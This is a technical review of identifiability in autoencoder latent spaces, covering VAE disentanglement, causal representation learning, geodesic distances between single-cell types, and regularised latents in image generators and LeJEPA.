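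To see which axes this favours, Rolínek and colleagues looked at the reconstruction error that the noise adds. Around a given latent point, the decoder is approximately linear, and its Jacobian matrix $J$ describes how the image responds to small changes. Column $c_j$ is the change in the image per unit change in latent coordinate $j$. Noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$ in each coordinate therefore adds an expected squared error of

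$$\sum_j \lVert c_j\rVert^2\sigma_j^2.$$

The encoder could reduce this error by shrinking all the noise, but the KL penalty grows as the noise shrinks. In a trained VAE, each coordinate is usually either unused by the decoder or active with little noise. For the active coordinates, the noise-dependent part of the KL penalty is close to $-\sum_j\log\sigma_j$. A given penalty therefore fixes the product of their standard deviations, and the encoder can only change how precision is divided among them.

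The best allocation gives a coordinate with a large effect on the image less noise, until every term in the sum is equal. With $d$ active coordinates, the remaining error is

$$d\,\Big(\prod_j \lVert c_j\rVert\,\sigma_j\Big)^{2/d}.$$

Since the product of the $\sigma_j$ is fixed, the only way left to reduce the error is to rotate the latent space to make the product of the column lengths smaller. Rotation changes the lengths of the columns but not the volume of the box they span. By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the lengths is at least this volume, and equals it only if the columns are orthogonal. So the noise favours axes whose effects on the image are orthogonal.

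Rolínek and colleagues consider a decoder with two latent coordinates and three pixels. The first coordinate changes the pixels by 4, −3 and 5, and the second changes them by 1, 1 and −1. The squared column lengths are 50 and 3, so the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{50\times 3}$, or 24.5, times the fixed product of the two standard deviations. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees makes the squared lengths 30.5 and 22.5. Their sum is still 53, but the smallest error rises to 52.4 times that product. The original axes aren't quite the best, because their columns aren't orthogonal, and a small rotation from them would reduce the multiple to 23.2.

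This resembles PCA, which also looks for orthogonal directions with very unequal variance, except that a nonlinear VAE does so separately around each point. The mechanism does not determine the orientation of two coordinates whose columns are orthogonal and equally long, because rotating them preserves both properties.

To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues gave a β-VAE an encoder that could output a full covariance matrix, which should remove the preference. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score, a variant of the MIG, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. The decoder's columns also became almost as far from orthogonal as those of a random decoder. On synthetic data made by applying a linear map to points in a square, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.71.

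Because only one design choice was changed, this is good causal evidence that the diagonal covariance matters. The preference isn't strong, though, since 0.33 is still far from 1 and results varied a lot between seeds. The theorem behind it also assumes that the rotation can be chosen freely at each data point, whereas a real decoder has to fit all the points with one set of weights.

### When orthogonal directions are true factors

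Orthogonal effects on the image and independent factors of the data are different things, and Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, set out when they coincide. Allen calls a model disentangled if the density of the images it generates splits into independent one-dimensional densities, each controlled by its own latent coordinate. For smooth decoders that don't map two latent points to the same image, this happens exactly when two conditions hold almost everywhere:

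- changes in different latent coordinates have orthogonal effects on the image, and
- how strongly a coordinate affects the image depends only on that coordinate's own value.

Polar coordinates meet the first condition but not the second. Moving outwards is at right angles to moving around the centre, but the same change of angle moves a point further when the point is further from the centre. So a decoder could satisfy everything in Rolínek and colleagues' argument and still not be disentangled in Allen's sense.

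Allen connects the conditions to the encoder with an exact formula. In a VAE whose decoder $d$ assumes Gaussian pixel noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best encoder covariance for an image $x$ satisfies

$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[J_z^\top J_z - (x-d(z))^\top H_z\Big],$$

where $J_z$ and $H_z$ contain the decoder's first and second derivatives. The columns of $J_z$ are orthogonal exactly when $J_z^\top J_z$ is diagonal. If the encoder's covariance is both optimal and diagonal, the whole average on the right must be diagonal as well.

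This constraint is weaker than disentanglement requires. The average can be diagonal even if the decoder's columns are not orthogonal at individual points, and the two terms inside it can cancel. The constraint also applies only where the encoder places its samples. Allen suggests that these gaps explain why disentanglement varies so much between runs. A larger $\beta$ widens the encoder's distributions, which spreads the constraint over more of the latent space and makes neighbouring distributions overlap. In experiments on dSprites averaged over five runs, disentanglement broadly increased with $\beta$ for diagonal encoders but showed no clear trend for full ones.

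Allen also proves an identifiability theorem. If the data come from a process that meets both conditions, and a VAE that also meets them fits the data exactly, the VAE recovers the independent components up to their order and sign, provided the density is not too symmetric. The theorem doesn't contradict Locatello and colleagues, because its assumptions exclude their scrambled decoders.

The theorem's "factors" may also differ from the variables that generated the data. Suppose two independent standard Gaussian variables $a$ and $b$ produce two pixels, $a+b$ and $b$. A linear VAE with a diagonal encoder recovers the principal components, the first of which is proportional to $0.53a + 0.85b$. This is disentangled under Allen's definition, because the components are independent and each has its own latent coordinate, but no single coordinate can be used to change $a$ without also changing $b$.

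### Small changes to the images

If VAEs separate factors because the factors happen to lie along the directions that the noise favours, then breaking this alignment should stop VAEs from separating them, even if the factors don't change. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) set out to break the alignment in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*.

They first trained β-VAEs from several random starts and kept the most and the least disentangled. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, with a cap on the change to any pixel. The pattern depended only on the image's factors and was meant to make the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled model's latent vectors and harder from the disentangled model's. Finally, they trained new models from scratch on the altered images. As a control, they added random pixel noise with the same cap.

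These are the average MIG scores on Shapes3D, over ten seeds:

| Method | Original images | Targeted change | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.06 on the original images, so the targeted change removed nearly all of the β-VAE's advantage. Random noise did not have this effect. PCL, a non-VAE method that learns from the order of images in a sequence, was unaffected, which suggests that the factors remained recoverable. Stronger penalties restored some of the lost score, but mainly once the models had begun to drop factors altogether.

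The results on dSprites are weaker. The targeted change lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14. FactorVAE's score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 with the targeted change and further, to 0.16, with random noise, so the alignment can't be the whole explanation there. Zietlow and colleagues also designed their patterns to defeat β-VAEs. The experiment shows that a VAE's success depends on a fragile property of the images, but they leave open how often natural images have that property.

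SlowVAE's drop is perhaps the most instructive. The model assumes that only a few factors change between successive frames, which makes its factors provably identifiable. This means that the right solution is unique, but doesn't guarantee that training finds it. SlowVAE failed much as the other VAEs did, which Zietlow and colleagues take as a sign that in practice it relied more on the local structure of the images than on the sequence.

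### What makes the coordinates identifiable

The impossibility theorem assumes that all the data come from one unchanging distribution and that nothing else is known about the factors. Much recent work drops one of these assumptions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists extra sources of information that researchers have used, including interventions, different environments, time, paired examples and multiple views of the same scene. Many of the methods that use this information belong to causal representation learning, which allows latent variables to influence one another instead of assuming that they are independent.

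Interventions help because they change some factors and leave others alone. For example, an experiment might raise the variance of one of two independent standard Gaussian factors from 1 to 4. In the original coordinates, only one distribution changes. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, both variances rise to 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5 appears. If we know that the experiment affected just one factor, we can reject the rotated coordinates, even though they fitted the original data equally well.

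In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to images of a simulated robot arm with six joints. They intervened on one joint at a time, changing how its angles were distributed, and trained a model, without using joint angles, so that each intervention affected a single latent coordinate. Typical errors in the estimated angles ranged from about 7 to 27 degrees, depending on the joint. A supervised model trained on 5% of the labels, about 6,500 poses, had errors of 7 to 22 degrees, and one trained on all the labels had errors of 2 to 6 degrees. The comparison slightly favours the unsupervised model, because Acartürk and colleagues used 1,000 labelled samples to convert its coordinates into angles.

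They also studied weaker interventions that change several factors at once. Under certain conditions, these identify the affected group of variables but not the individual variables within it. They then reserved a block of latent coordinates for the joint angles in a test on videos where other joints also moved and even these conditions did not hold. A flexible regression on the block explained 23% of the variance in the angles without the intervention-based penalty and 61% with it. However, the share that the whole latent vector explained fell from 77% to 67%, so the penalty lost some information.

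Intervening on every factor separately may be impractical when there are many of them. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) proved in *Beyond identifiability* that the number of interventions need only grow logarithmically with the number of factors, even if each intervention affects several unknown variables. This is plausible because ten interventions can give each of 1,024 factors a different pattern of being changed or left alone. The paper also gives guarantees for finite data, whereas identifiability theorems usually assume unlimited data.

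Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a test of these methods on real measurements, using a tunnel containing a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and light sensors. The five factors are the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the angles of the two filters. A simple supervised model can recover all five from the images, so the images contain the necessary information.

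Gamella and colleagues tested one method based on interventions, one based on multiple views and one based on time, and none recovered the factors consistently. They gave the intervention method 60,000 photographs, including 10,000 for an intervention on each factor. The average correlation between its coordinates and the true factors was 0.285, with 1 being perfect. On simulated images with the same settings, it was 0.891. The main difference is that the real camera adds noise, while the simulator always produces the same image for the same settings. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to this noise. The multiple-view method failed to separate the two filter angles, even though one view included a sensor reading that tracked one of the angles almost perfectly.

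Acartürk and colleagues got their good results in noise-free simulation, so those results don't show whether newer methods would pass this test. Most of the methods that Gamella and colleagues tried also failed on the simulated images, which suggests problems in training as well as in the assumptions.

Paired examples, such as two versions of a sentence that differ in tone, can identify the concepts that vary between them. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on such pairs that provably recovers the varying concepts up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't tell them apart. The same limit applies to natural variation of any kind, since two factors that change together in every environment or at every moment look like one.

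A preference for few links between latent coordinates and observed variables, as in *DSReg*, needs no extra data. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also penalises these links, and shows how overlaps between them can isolate a factor. If one observed variable depends on factors 1 and 2 and another on factors 1 and 3, factor 1 can be isolated because it is the only one they share. Even when the links are too similar to separate every coordinate, the theory guarantees that factors shared by two groups of variables don't mix with factors that affect only one of the groups.

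The practical gains so far are modest. Adding the penalty to FactorVAE raised DCI Disentanglement from 0.484 to 0.575 on Shapes3D and from 0.135 to 0.144 on Cars3D. These experiments used only three seeds, and the results varied considerably between them. A diffusion model on a third data set did slightly worse with the penalty. As with the blob images, different factors in these pictures often change the same pixels, which may limit the penalty's effect.

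Labels are the most direct remedy, and even a few unreliable ones can fix the position of part of a latent space. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes a small autoencoder that compresses colours to four numbers. During training, one penalty pulled colours labelled "red" towards a chosen point, although pure red received the label only about half the time. Other penalties pulled vivid colours towards a plane and all the latent vectors towards unit length. The hues formed a colour wheel with red in the intended place. The wheel is circular because points of unit length in a plane must lie on a circle. The label gave red a known position, but fixing red alone still allows a mirror image of the wheel. This was also a toy problem, and there is no proof that the rest of the layout is unique.

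Even a coordinate that follows exactly one factor usually has no fixed scale. Most identifiability theorems for nonlinear models allow each coordinate to be stretched unevenly, so a latent value of 2 needn't represent twice as much of the factor as a value of 1. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) avoids this by using latent variables that take a limited set of values, such as the presence or absence of a trait. Under mild conditions, the data determine everything about these variables except which label goes with which value.

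## Distances between cell types in a retrained autoencoder

Biologists who use latent spaces rarely interpret single coordinates, so it may not trouble them that a VAE's axes are not identifiable. They care more about the distances between cells, but these can also be unreliable. In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a model from scratch on measurements of gene activity in brain cells. The cells formed similar clusters each time, but the average distances between cell types changed considerably from run to run.

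Such data come from single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. The result for each cell is a list of thousands of counts, which a VAE such as scVI compresses into a short latent vector.

### What biologists do with the distances

Cwycyshyn, Stansbury and colleagues (2026), in *Transcriptional landscape of direct reprogramming toward the hematopoietic lineage*, tried to turn human fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, directly into blood stem cells. Functional tests for blood stem cells only work once the conversion is complete, so the researchers needed another way to judge partly converted cells. They computed each cell's average distance to fibroblasts and to real blood stem cells in an scVI latent space. The two clusters that had changed most were still closer to fibroblasts by Euclidean distance, but closer to blood stem cells by cosine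 distance.

Cwycyshyn and colleagues conclude that these cells had gained some blood-cell activity and kept part of their old identity. The activity of known marker genes supports this conclusion. The disagreement between the two distances is weaker evidence, because training does not necessarily determine either distance, just as it left cosine similarities arbitrary in the recommender model.

*Comprehensive Lineage Tracing Maps the Landscape of Cell Fate Decisions* uses an scVI latent space to compare mouse embryos. It scores their similarity from 0 for the most distant pair to 1 for the closest. This scaling cancels any uniform stretching of the latent space, but stretching some regions more than others would still change the scores.

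Even the clusters are only roughly stable. Han (2026), in *Reproducible quantum clustering for single-cell transcriptome atlases*, reports that retraining scVI with a new seed moved 14% of cells and changed the marker genes of rare cell types. Han was promoting a rival method that needs no training, so the comparison isn't neutral. *Reproducible, incremental representation learning with Rosetta VAE* (2022) found that a standard VAE's latent space changed even when the seed was reused, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. The paper's remedy is to save a few data points with their latent positions and train later models to put them back in the same places. This reproduces the layout from the first run, which is itself arbitrary.

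### The dispute over cell maps

Biologists usually view these data as two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep near neighbours close together. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that the maps distort the data so badly that they are counterproductive even for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the gene-activity data, and typically fewer than 14 matched.

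They also found millions of groups of three to eight cells that were all about equally far from one another. On a plane, at most three points can be equally far apart. The distances were small in some groups and large in others, but both kinds of group looked equally scattered on the map.

As a demonstration, Chari and Pachter wrote a program called Picasso that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. They scored each map on how well it preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type, and the elephant scored about as well as the t-SNE and UMAP maps.

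Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. Lause and colleagues instead tested how well a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map predict its type. Accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP on all three data sets, and below 62% for the elephant and for two-dimensional PCA. Most of a cell's original neighbours were still replaced on the map, but usually by cells of the same type. The type labels came from clustering the data, which could favour maps that show clusters. To rule this out, they simulated cells with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

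The two sides disagree about whether the maps are useful for exploration, but they agree that the maps distort distances. Lause and colleagues also advise against using them for quantitative analysis. The distance between two clusters on a map is therefore poor evidence of how closely the cell types are related.

Syrota and colleagues suggest that identifiable latent distances would have made the whole dispute unnecessary. This seems too strong, because flattening data to two dimensions distorts even identifiable distances. Distances in an autoencoder with 50 latent coordinates can also change between training runs without any flattening.

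### Measuring a path by what it decodes to

Syrota and colleagues deal with the changes between runs by measuring distances through the decoder. They find the length of a latent path by decoding every point on it and measuring the path that the outputs trace on the curved surface formed by all the decoder's possible outputs. The latent space is like a flat map of hilly country, and the surface is like the ground. A route's length on paper depends on the map's projection, but its length over the ground stays the same.

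If $J(z)$ is the decoder's Jacobian, a small step $v$ from the latent point $z$ changes the output by about $J(z)v$. The squared length of this change is $v^\top J(z)^\top J(z)\,v$. The matrix in the middle,

$$M(z) = J(z)^\top J(z),$$

is the pullback metric. A latent path $\gamma(t)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, then has length

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma'(t)^\top M(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)}\;dt.$$

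The geodesic distance between two latent points is the length of the geodesic, the shortest path between them. It can be greater than the straight-line distance between their decoded outputs, because the straight line may pass through data that the decoder can't produce.

Suppose the data are numbers between 1 and 2. The decoders $f_a(z) = z$ on the interval from 1 to 2 and $f_b(z) = z^2$ on the interval from 1 to $\sqrt2$ both produce exactly these numbers. If $z$ is uniform in the first model and has density $2z$ in the second, their outputs also have the same distribution, so no amount of data could distinguish the two models.

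The outputs 1, 1.5 and 2 come from the latent points 1, 1.5 and 2 in the first model, and from 1, 1.225 and 1.414 in the second.

| Outputs | Latent gap, first model | Latent gap, second model | Decoded length, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.5 |

The middle point is halfway between the others in the first latent space, but in the second it is nearer to the point for 2. The decoded lengths are the same in both spaces. The second decoder has slope $2z$, so the decoded length from 1 to 1.225 is $\int_1^{1.225} 2z\,dz = 1.225^2 - 1^2$, or about 0.5, and the decoded length from the middle point to the point for 2 is also about 0.5.

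### Why equally good decoders must agree

Syrota and colleagues prove that geodesic distances agree in this way for all smooth decoders that meet four conditions:

- The latent space is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- The decoder is injective, so no two latent points give the same output.
- The Jacobian has full column rank everywhere, so a small step in any latent direction changes the output.
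- All the decoders have the same set of possible outputs.

Suppose two such models generate the same distribution of data. We can translate a point from the first latent space to the second by decoding it with $f_a$ and finding the latent point that $f_b$ decodes to the same output. This point exists because the decoders share their outputs, and it is unique because $f_b$ is injective. The translation $A$ therefore satisfies $f_b(A(z)) = f_a(z)$, and the remaining conditions ensure that $A$ and its inverse are smooth. In the example, $A(z) = \sqrt z$.

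By the chain rule, $J_bJ_A = J_a$, where $J_b$ is taken at the translated point. It follows that

$$J_a^\top J_a = J_A^\top\,(J_b^\top J_b)\,J_A.$$

A small step $v$ in the first space therefore has the same decoded length as the translated step $J_Av$ in the second. A path's length is the sum of its steps, so every path is as long as its translation. Shortest paths therefore translate to shortest paths, and the geodesic distances agree. The same argument applies to angles and volumes if they are measured with the pullback metric.

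Ordinary Euclidean distances in the latent space have no such guarantee. Syrota and colleagues show that using them as the metric means assuming that the decoded surface has no curvature, like a sheet of paper that can roll up but not stretch.

Palma, Rybakov and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation*, make this assumption on purpose. Many tools for single-cell data treat a change of cell state as a straight line in the latent space. Their method, FlatVI, adds the penalty

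$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M(z) - \alpha I\rVert^2$$

to the VAE's loss, where $\alpha$ is a scale that the model learns. This pushes the pullback metric towards the same multiple of the identity everywhere, so that straight latent lines become approximate geodesics. In simulations, FlatVI recovered the parameters behind the data about as well as a standard VAE did.

The method also assumes a single shortest path between any two cell states. Palma and colleagues consider this reasonable for processes that don't repeat, such as the development of a mature cell type. The assumption fails on a loop such as the cycle of cell division, where two opposite points have two equally short paths between them. Because the penalty favours flatness, a flat latent space from FlatVI is not evidence that the data themselves are flat.

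### Thirty retrained models

Syrota and colleagues tested their theory on images rather than on the gene data from their opening example. The first experiment used three classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and a model with two latent coordinates and a decoder that is injective by design. The second used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, and an ordinary convolutional VAE with 64 latent coordinates and a decoder that need not be injective.

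For each data set, they trained 30 models from different seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in every model. They then computed each pair's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its distance across the models divided by the mean. On both data sets, the coefficients were lower on average and less spread out for geodesic distances than for Euclidean ones.

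The paper shows the coefficients only as histograms, but it reports a t-test comparing the two distances, with $t = -8.64$ for the digits and $-22.33$ for the faces. Both p-values are 1.00 because the test used an unusual null hypothesis, that geodesic distances vary less, and the data gave no reason to reject it. With the opposite null, the p-values would be close to 0. These statistics probably overstate the certainty, because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and so are not independent.

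The coefficient of variation also counts a uniform change of scale as instability. If one run doubled every latent distance, the Euclidean coefficients would rise, although the ranking of the distances would stay the same. Geodesic distances avoid this because the data determine their scale. So some of their advantage may come from avoiding changes of scale, which would not mislead a biologist who only wants to know which cell types are closest.

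For the faces, moving along a geodesic and moving along a straight latent line produced very similar images, even though the distances differed.

### Choosing how to measure the data

The pullback metric depends on how we measure distance between outputs. In the example with numbers from 1 to 2, a logarithmic scale would make the distance from 1 to 1.5 about 0.41 and the distance from 1.5 to 2 about 0.29. The two models would give the same distances on this scale too, so identifiability doesn't determine which scale to use.

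Syrota and colleagues reply that most data have units of measurement, which makes the choice easier, and that it is better to make the choice openly. Gene counts have units, but there are still several reasonable ways to compare them. Chari and Pachter prefer the sum of absolute differences to Euclidean distance because they found it distinguishes near cells from far ones more clearly. That measure doesn't fit the formula $J^\top J$, which assumes Euclidean distance between outputs.

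Palma and colleagues use the Fisher information metric, which measures how easily one could use samples to tell two probability distributions apart. The pullback metric becomes $J^\top GJ$, where $G$ is the Fisher information matrix of the decoder's output distribution. They model the counts with a negative binomial distribution, but the effect on distances is easier to see with the simpler Poisson distribution. For a single gene with mean counts $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ in two cells, the Fisher distance is $2\,|\sqrt{\mu_1} - \sqrt{\mu_2}|$. A change from 1 to 4 has length 2, and a change from 100 to 103 has length about 0.3, while Euclidean distance gives 3 for both. Cell types that differ mainly in rarely active genes would therefore look further apart under the Fisher metric.

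*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that Euclidean distance between the pixels of two images matches human perception badly and is very sensitive to changes that people can't see. Distance between a standard classifier's internal features has a similar weakness, because tiny adversarial changes to an image can alter those features greatly. So even a reproducible geodesic distance between two faces may not reflect how alike they look.

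### Where the guarantee weakens

VAEs can violate the condition that the decoder be injective. For instance, a decoder that computes $z^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1 maps both −0.5 and 0.5 to 0.25. The translation between latent spaces is then no longer unique. Geodesic distances were still more stable on the faces, even though Syrota and colleagues had no guarantee of injectivity. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one data set and doesn't extend the theorem.

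A VAE can also violate the rank condition by ignoring a latent coordinate. The corresponding column of the Jacobian is then zero, and points that differ only in that coordinate are at distance zero. Syrota and colleagues checked the rank after training the face model and found no such problem.

Regions with few or no cells are probably the greatest difficulty in measuring distances between cell types, because a path between two clusters may have to cross one. Training does little to constrain the decoder there. If the decoder's output happened to be nearly constant across such a region, the pullback metric would make paths through it misleadingly short.

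To discourage such shortcuts, Syrota and colleagues trained eight decoders for each model. They divide a candidate path into short steps and decode the two ends of each step with decoders picked at random from the eight. They then adjust the path to minimise the sum of squared differences between the outputs. The decoders tend to disagree in regions without data, which increases the sum, so the best path avoids those regions where possible. A geodesic from a 7 to a 0, for example, crossed between the digit classes where the model had little uncertainty.

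If two cell types have no intermediate forms, however, every path between them crosses a region without data, and the distance depends heavily on how the decoders extrapolate there. Using several decoders and averaging out the differences between them may also be simply what made the geodesic distances more stable, a benefit the Euclidean distances did not have.

### Perturbing, decoding and re-encoding

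Some of a VAE's latent coordinates may carry no information. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2022) find these coordinates by decoding a latent vector $z$ and re-encoding the output. A VAE's decoder is trained to produce the same output despite the encoder's noise, so decoding discards much of the noise in $z$, and re-encoding recovers the part that affected the output. Leeb and colleagues call the re-encoded vector the latent response, written here as $h(z)$.

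They replace one coordinate $z_j$ with a new random value, giving a vector $\tilde z^{(j)}$, and measure how much each coordinate $k$ of the response changes:

$$R_{jk}^2 = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_k(\tilde z^{(j)}) - h_k(z)\big)^2\Big].$$

The diagonal entry $R_{jj}$ is 0 if coordinate $j$ has no effect that the encoder can detect, and 1 if re-encoding recovers the coordinate exactly. The value in the second case is 1 because the difference between two independent standard Gaussian values has variance 2, which the factor of one half cancels. Off-diagonal entries show whether changing one coordinate also affects others.

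Leeb and colleagues applied this to a β-VAE with 24 latent coordinates, trained on Shapes3D. The floor's colour took up two coordinates, each with a diagonal entry close to 1. Hue is circular, so a model needs two coordinates to represent it without a break.

The method can also correct misleading disentanglement scores. The decision trees behind the DCI score treated coordinate 4 as partly predictive of the object's size. But when Leeb and colleagues drew the new values from images that differed only in size, changing coordinate 4 had almost no effect (0.02, against 0.99 for coordinate 20). Changing coordinate 20 also shifted coordinate 4 (an entry of 0.17, against 0.03 for the reverse). So coordinate 4 was correlated with size because coordinate 20 influenced it, not because coordinate 4 controlled size.

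Latent responses can also reveal gaps between regions of data. If decoding and re-encoding a latent vector moves it a long way, this suggests that the vector lies in a gap. Leeb and colleagues trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on points from a double helix. When they decoded a straight line between two latent points, the output jumped from one strand to the other and back. When they used a map of the responses to choose a path that followed the data, the output stayed on the helix. Unlike a geodesic, this path depends on the layout of the latent space, so it could change with retraining.

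The response matrix depends on the axes too. If one coordinate is fully informative and the other is pure noise that re-encoding sets to zero, the matrix has a single entry of 1 and three zeros. After a 45-degree rotation, all four entries are 0.5, and the two coordinates look partly informative and linked. Leeb and colleagues acknowledge that their tools work best if the information already lies along the axes.

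Within that limit, latent responses could help with geodesic distances by identifying unused coordinates to remove before computing the pullback metric. But a real difference in the output would look like noise if the encoder did not detect it. Leeb and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and simple image sets, and their response maps require too much computation for large latent spaces.

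## Weakly and strongly regularised latents in image models

Most of the VAEs described so far applied the KL penalty at full strength or more. Image generators use autoencoders with a KL penalty so weak that it barely affects the latent space. LeJEPA, a method for training image encoders without labels, is at the other extreme and pushes the overall distribution of latent vectors towards a standard Gaussian. Both choices have practical benefits, but neither gives the individual coordinates a meaning.

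### Latents for image generation

Most image generators are trained in two stages (Dieleman, 2025, *Generative modelling in latent space*). Designers first train an autoencoder on images and freeze it. They then train a second model to produce new latent representations, which the autoencoder's decoder turns into images. The second model is usually a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data in many small steps.

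Modelling latents takes less compute than modelling pixels because there are fewer numbers. In Dieleman's example, the encoder turns a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid of vectors with 8 channels each. This reduces 196,608 numbers to 8,192, a factor of 24.

At full strength, the KL penalty would limit how much the latents can store and make the reconstructions much worse. Designers therefore usually scale it down by several orders of magnitude. To see the effect on a single latent coordinate, suppose that encoder noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $c\sigma^2/2$ to the reconstruction error. Adding $\beta$ times the KL penalty and minimising over $\sigma^2$ gives

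$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{\beta + c}.$$

If $c = 1$, the best standard deviation is 0.71 for $\beta = 1$, but only 0.001 for $\beta = 10^{-6}$. With so little noise, the distributions of different images hardly overlap, which removes most of the pressure to place similar images next to each other. In *Latent Space Characterization of Autoencoder Variants*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2024) found that VAEs have smooth latent spaces and that convolutional and denoising autoencoders do not. An autoencoder with a tiny KL penalty may not have a smooth latent space either.

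The penalty on the mean, $\beta\mu^2/2$, is also negligible for ordinary values, but it is 10,000 times larger for a mean of 300 than for a mean of 3. This fits Dieleman's view that the penalty mainly suppresses outliers and limits the scale of the latents, but is far too weak to make them Gaussian.

The reconstruction losses have more influence on what the latents contain. Designers usually combine three:

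- A regression loss compares pixels. Used alone, it gives blurry images, because fine detail contributes little to the total pixel error.
- A perceptual loss compares features that a frozen, pretrained network extracts from the original and the reconstruction.
- An adversarial loss trains another network to tell reconstructions from real images, and rewards the autoencoder for fooling it.

With all three, the decoder can fill a field with plausible grass without reproducing every blade, whereas a similar error in a dog's eyes would be obvious. The latents can then record where the grass is and leave out its exact pattern.

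### Reconstruction against ease of modelling

A finer grid or more channels allow better reconstructions, but they also give the second model more information to learn. The form of the information matters too. File formats such as PNG use entropy coding, which gives frequent patterns shorter codes. Entropy coding loses no information, but a small change to the image can change the code greatly, so the code would be hard for a generative model to learn. At the other extreme, latents with no information would be trivial to model. Dieleman knows of no reliable measure of how easy latents are to model that takes little compute, so designers have to train large generators to compare them.

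Some recent autoencoders add constraints to make the latents easier to model. EQ-VAE encourages consistency under rescaling and rotation, meaning that encoding a rotated image should give the same result as rotating the original image's latent grid. If $E$ is the encoder and $\tau$ the transformation, the aim is $E(\tau x) \approx \tau E(x)$. According to Dieleman, this makes the latent grid much smoother. Skorokhodov and colleagues found separately that such constraints bring the latents' mix of coarse and fine detail closer to that of ordinary images. VA-VAE instead encourages latents that can be used to predict a pretrained encoder's features.

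Latents for image generation are partly interpretable. Displayed in colour, the latents of Stable Diffusion look like noisy, low-resolution pictures in which one can still recognise the animals from the original images. Dieleman calls such latents "advanced pixels" because they capture local appearance but not the meaning of the scene. The encoder preserves the layout of the image, so a vector's position in the grid corresponds to a location in the image.

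The channels don't have this advantage. If we multiply the vector at every grid position by the same invertible matrix and let the decoder undo the change, the reconstructions stay the same. The latents also stay consistent under rotation, because rotating the image moves vectors around the grid without mixing their channels. Aligning the latents with a pretrained encoder doesn't determine the channels either if a learned linear map connects the two.

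In an ordinary VAE, the encoder's noise favours some axes over others, but the resulting difference in loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$. When $\beta$ is tiny, the noise gives the channels hardly any preferred orientation. The colours in pictures of Stable Diffusion's latents show the first three principal components, so those axes come from PCA rather than from the individual channels.

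### Collapse and random projections

Self-supervised encoders learn from unlabelled data. One kind, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), takes two views of the same image, such as two crops, and learns to predict the latent vector, or embedding, of one from that of the other. There is no decoder, so nothing forces the embeddings to retain information about the image. An encoder that maps every image to the same point makes perfect predictions, a failure known as representational collapse. In a partial form, called dimensional collapse, the embeddings fill only a few of the available dimensions.

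Earlier methods avoided collapse with a set of training tricks, such as a slowly updated copy of the encoder that supplies the prediction targets. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced these tricks with a penalty called sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation, or SIGReg. At each training step, SIGReg projects the embeddings in the current batch onto random directions and tests whether the projected values look like a sample from a standard Gaussian. For $n$ embeddings $u_j$ and a direction $a$ of length 1, the test statistic is

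$$T(a) = n\int \left|\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\mathrm{i}t\,a\cdot u_j} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt.$$

The average inside is the sample's characteristic function, which encodes its whole distribution. The second term is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, and $w(t)$ gives less weight to large values of $t$. If every embedding has collapsed to zero, the average is 1 for every $t$, while the Gaussian value at $t = 2$ is 0.14, so the penalty is large.

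SIGReg averages this statistic over many directions (Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024) and draws new directions at each step. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections onto every direction are standard Gaussian, the embeddings have an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which is the same in all directions. The total loss is $(1-\lambda)$ times the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times SIGReg, with a recommended $\lambda$ of 0.05.

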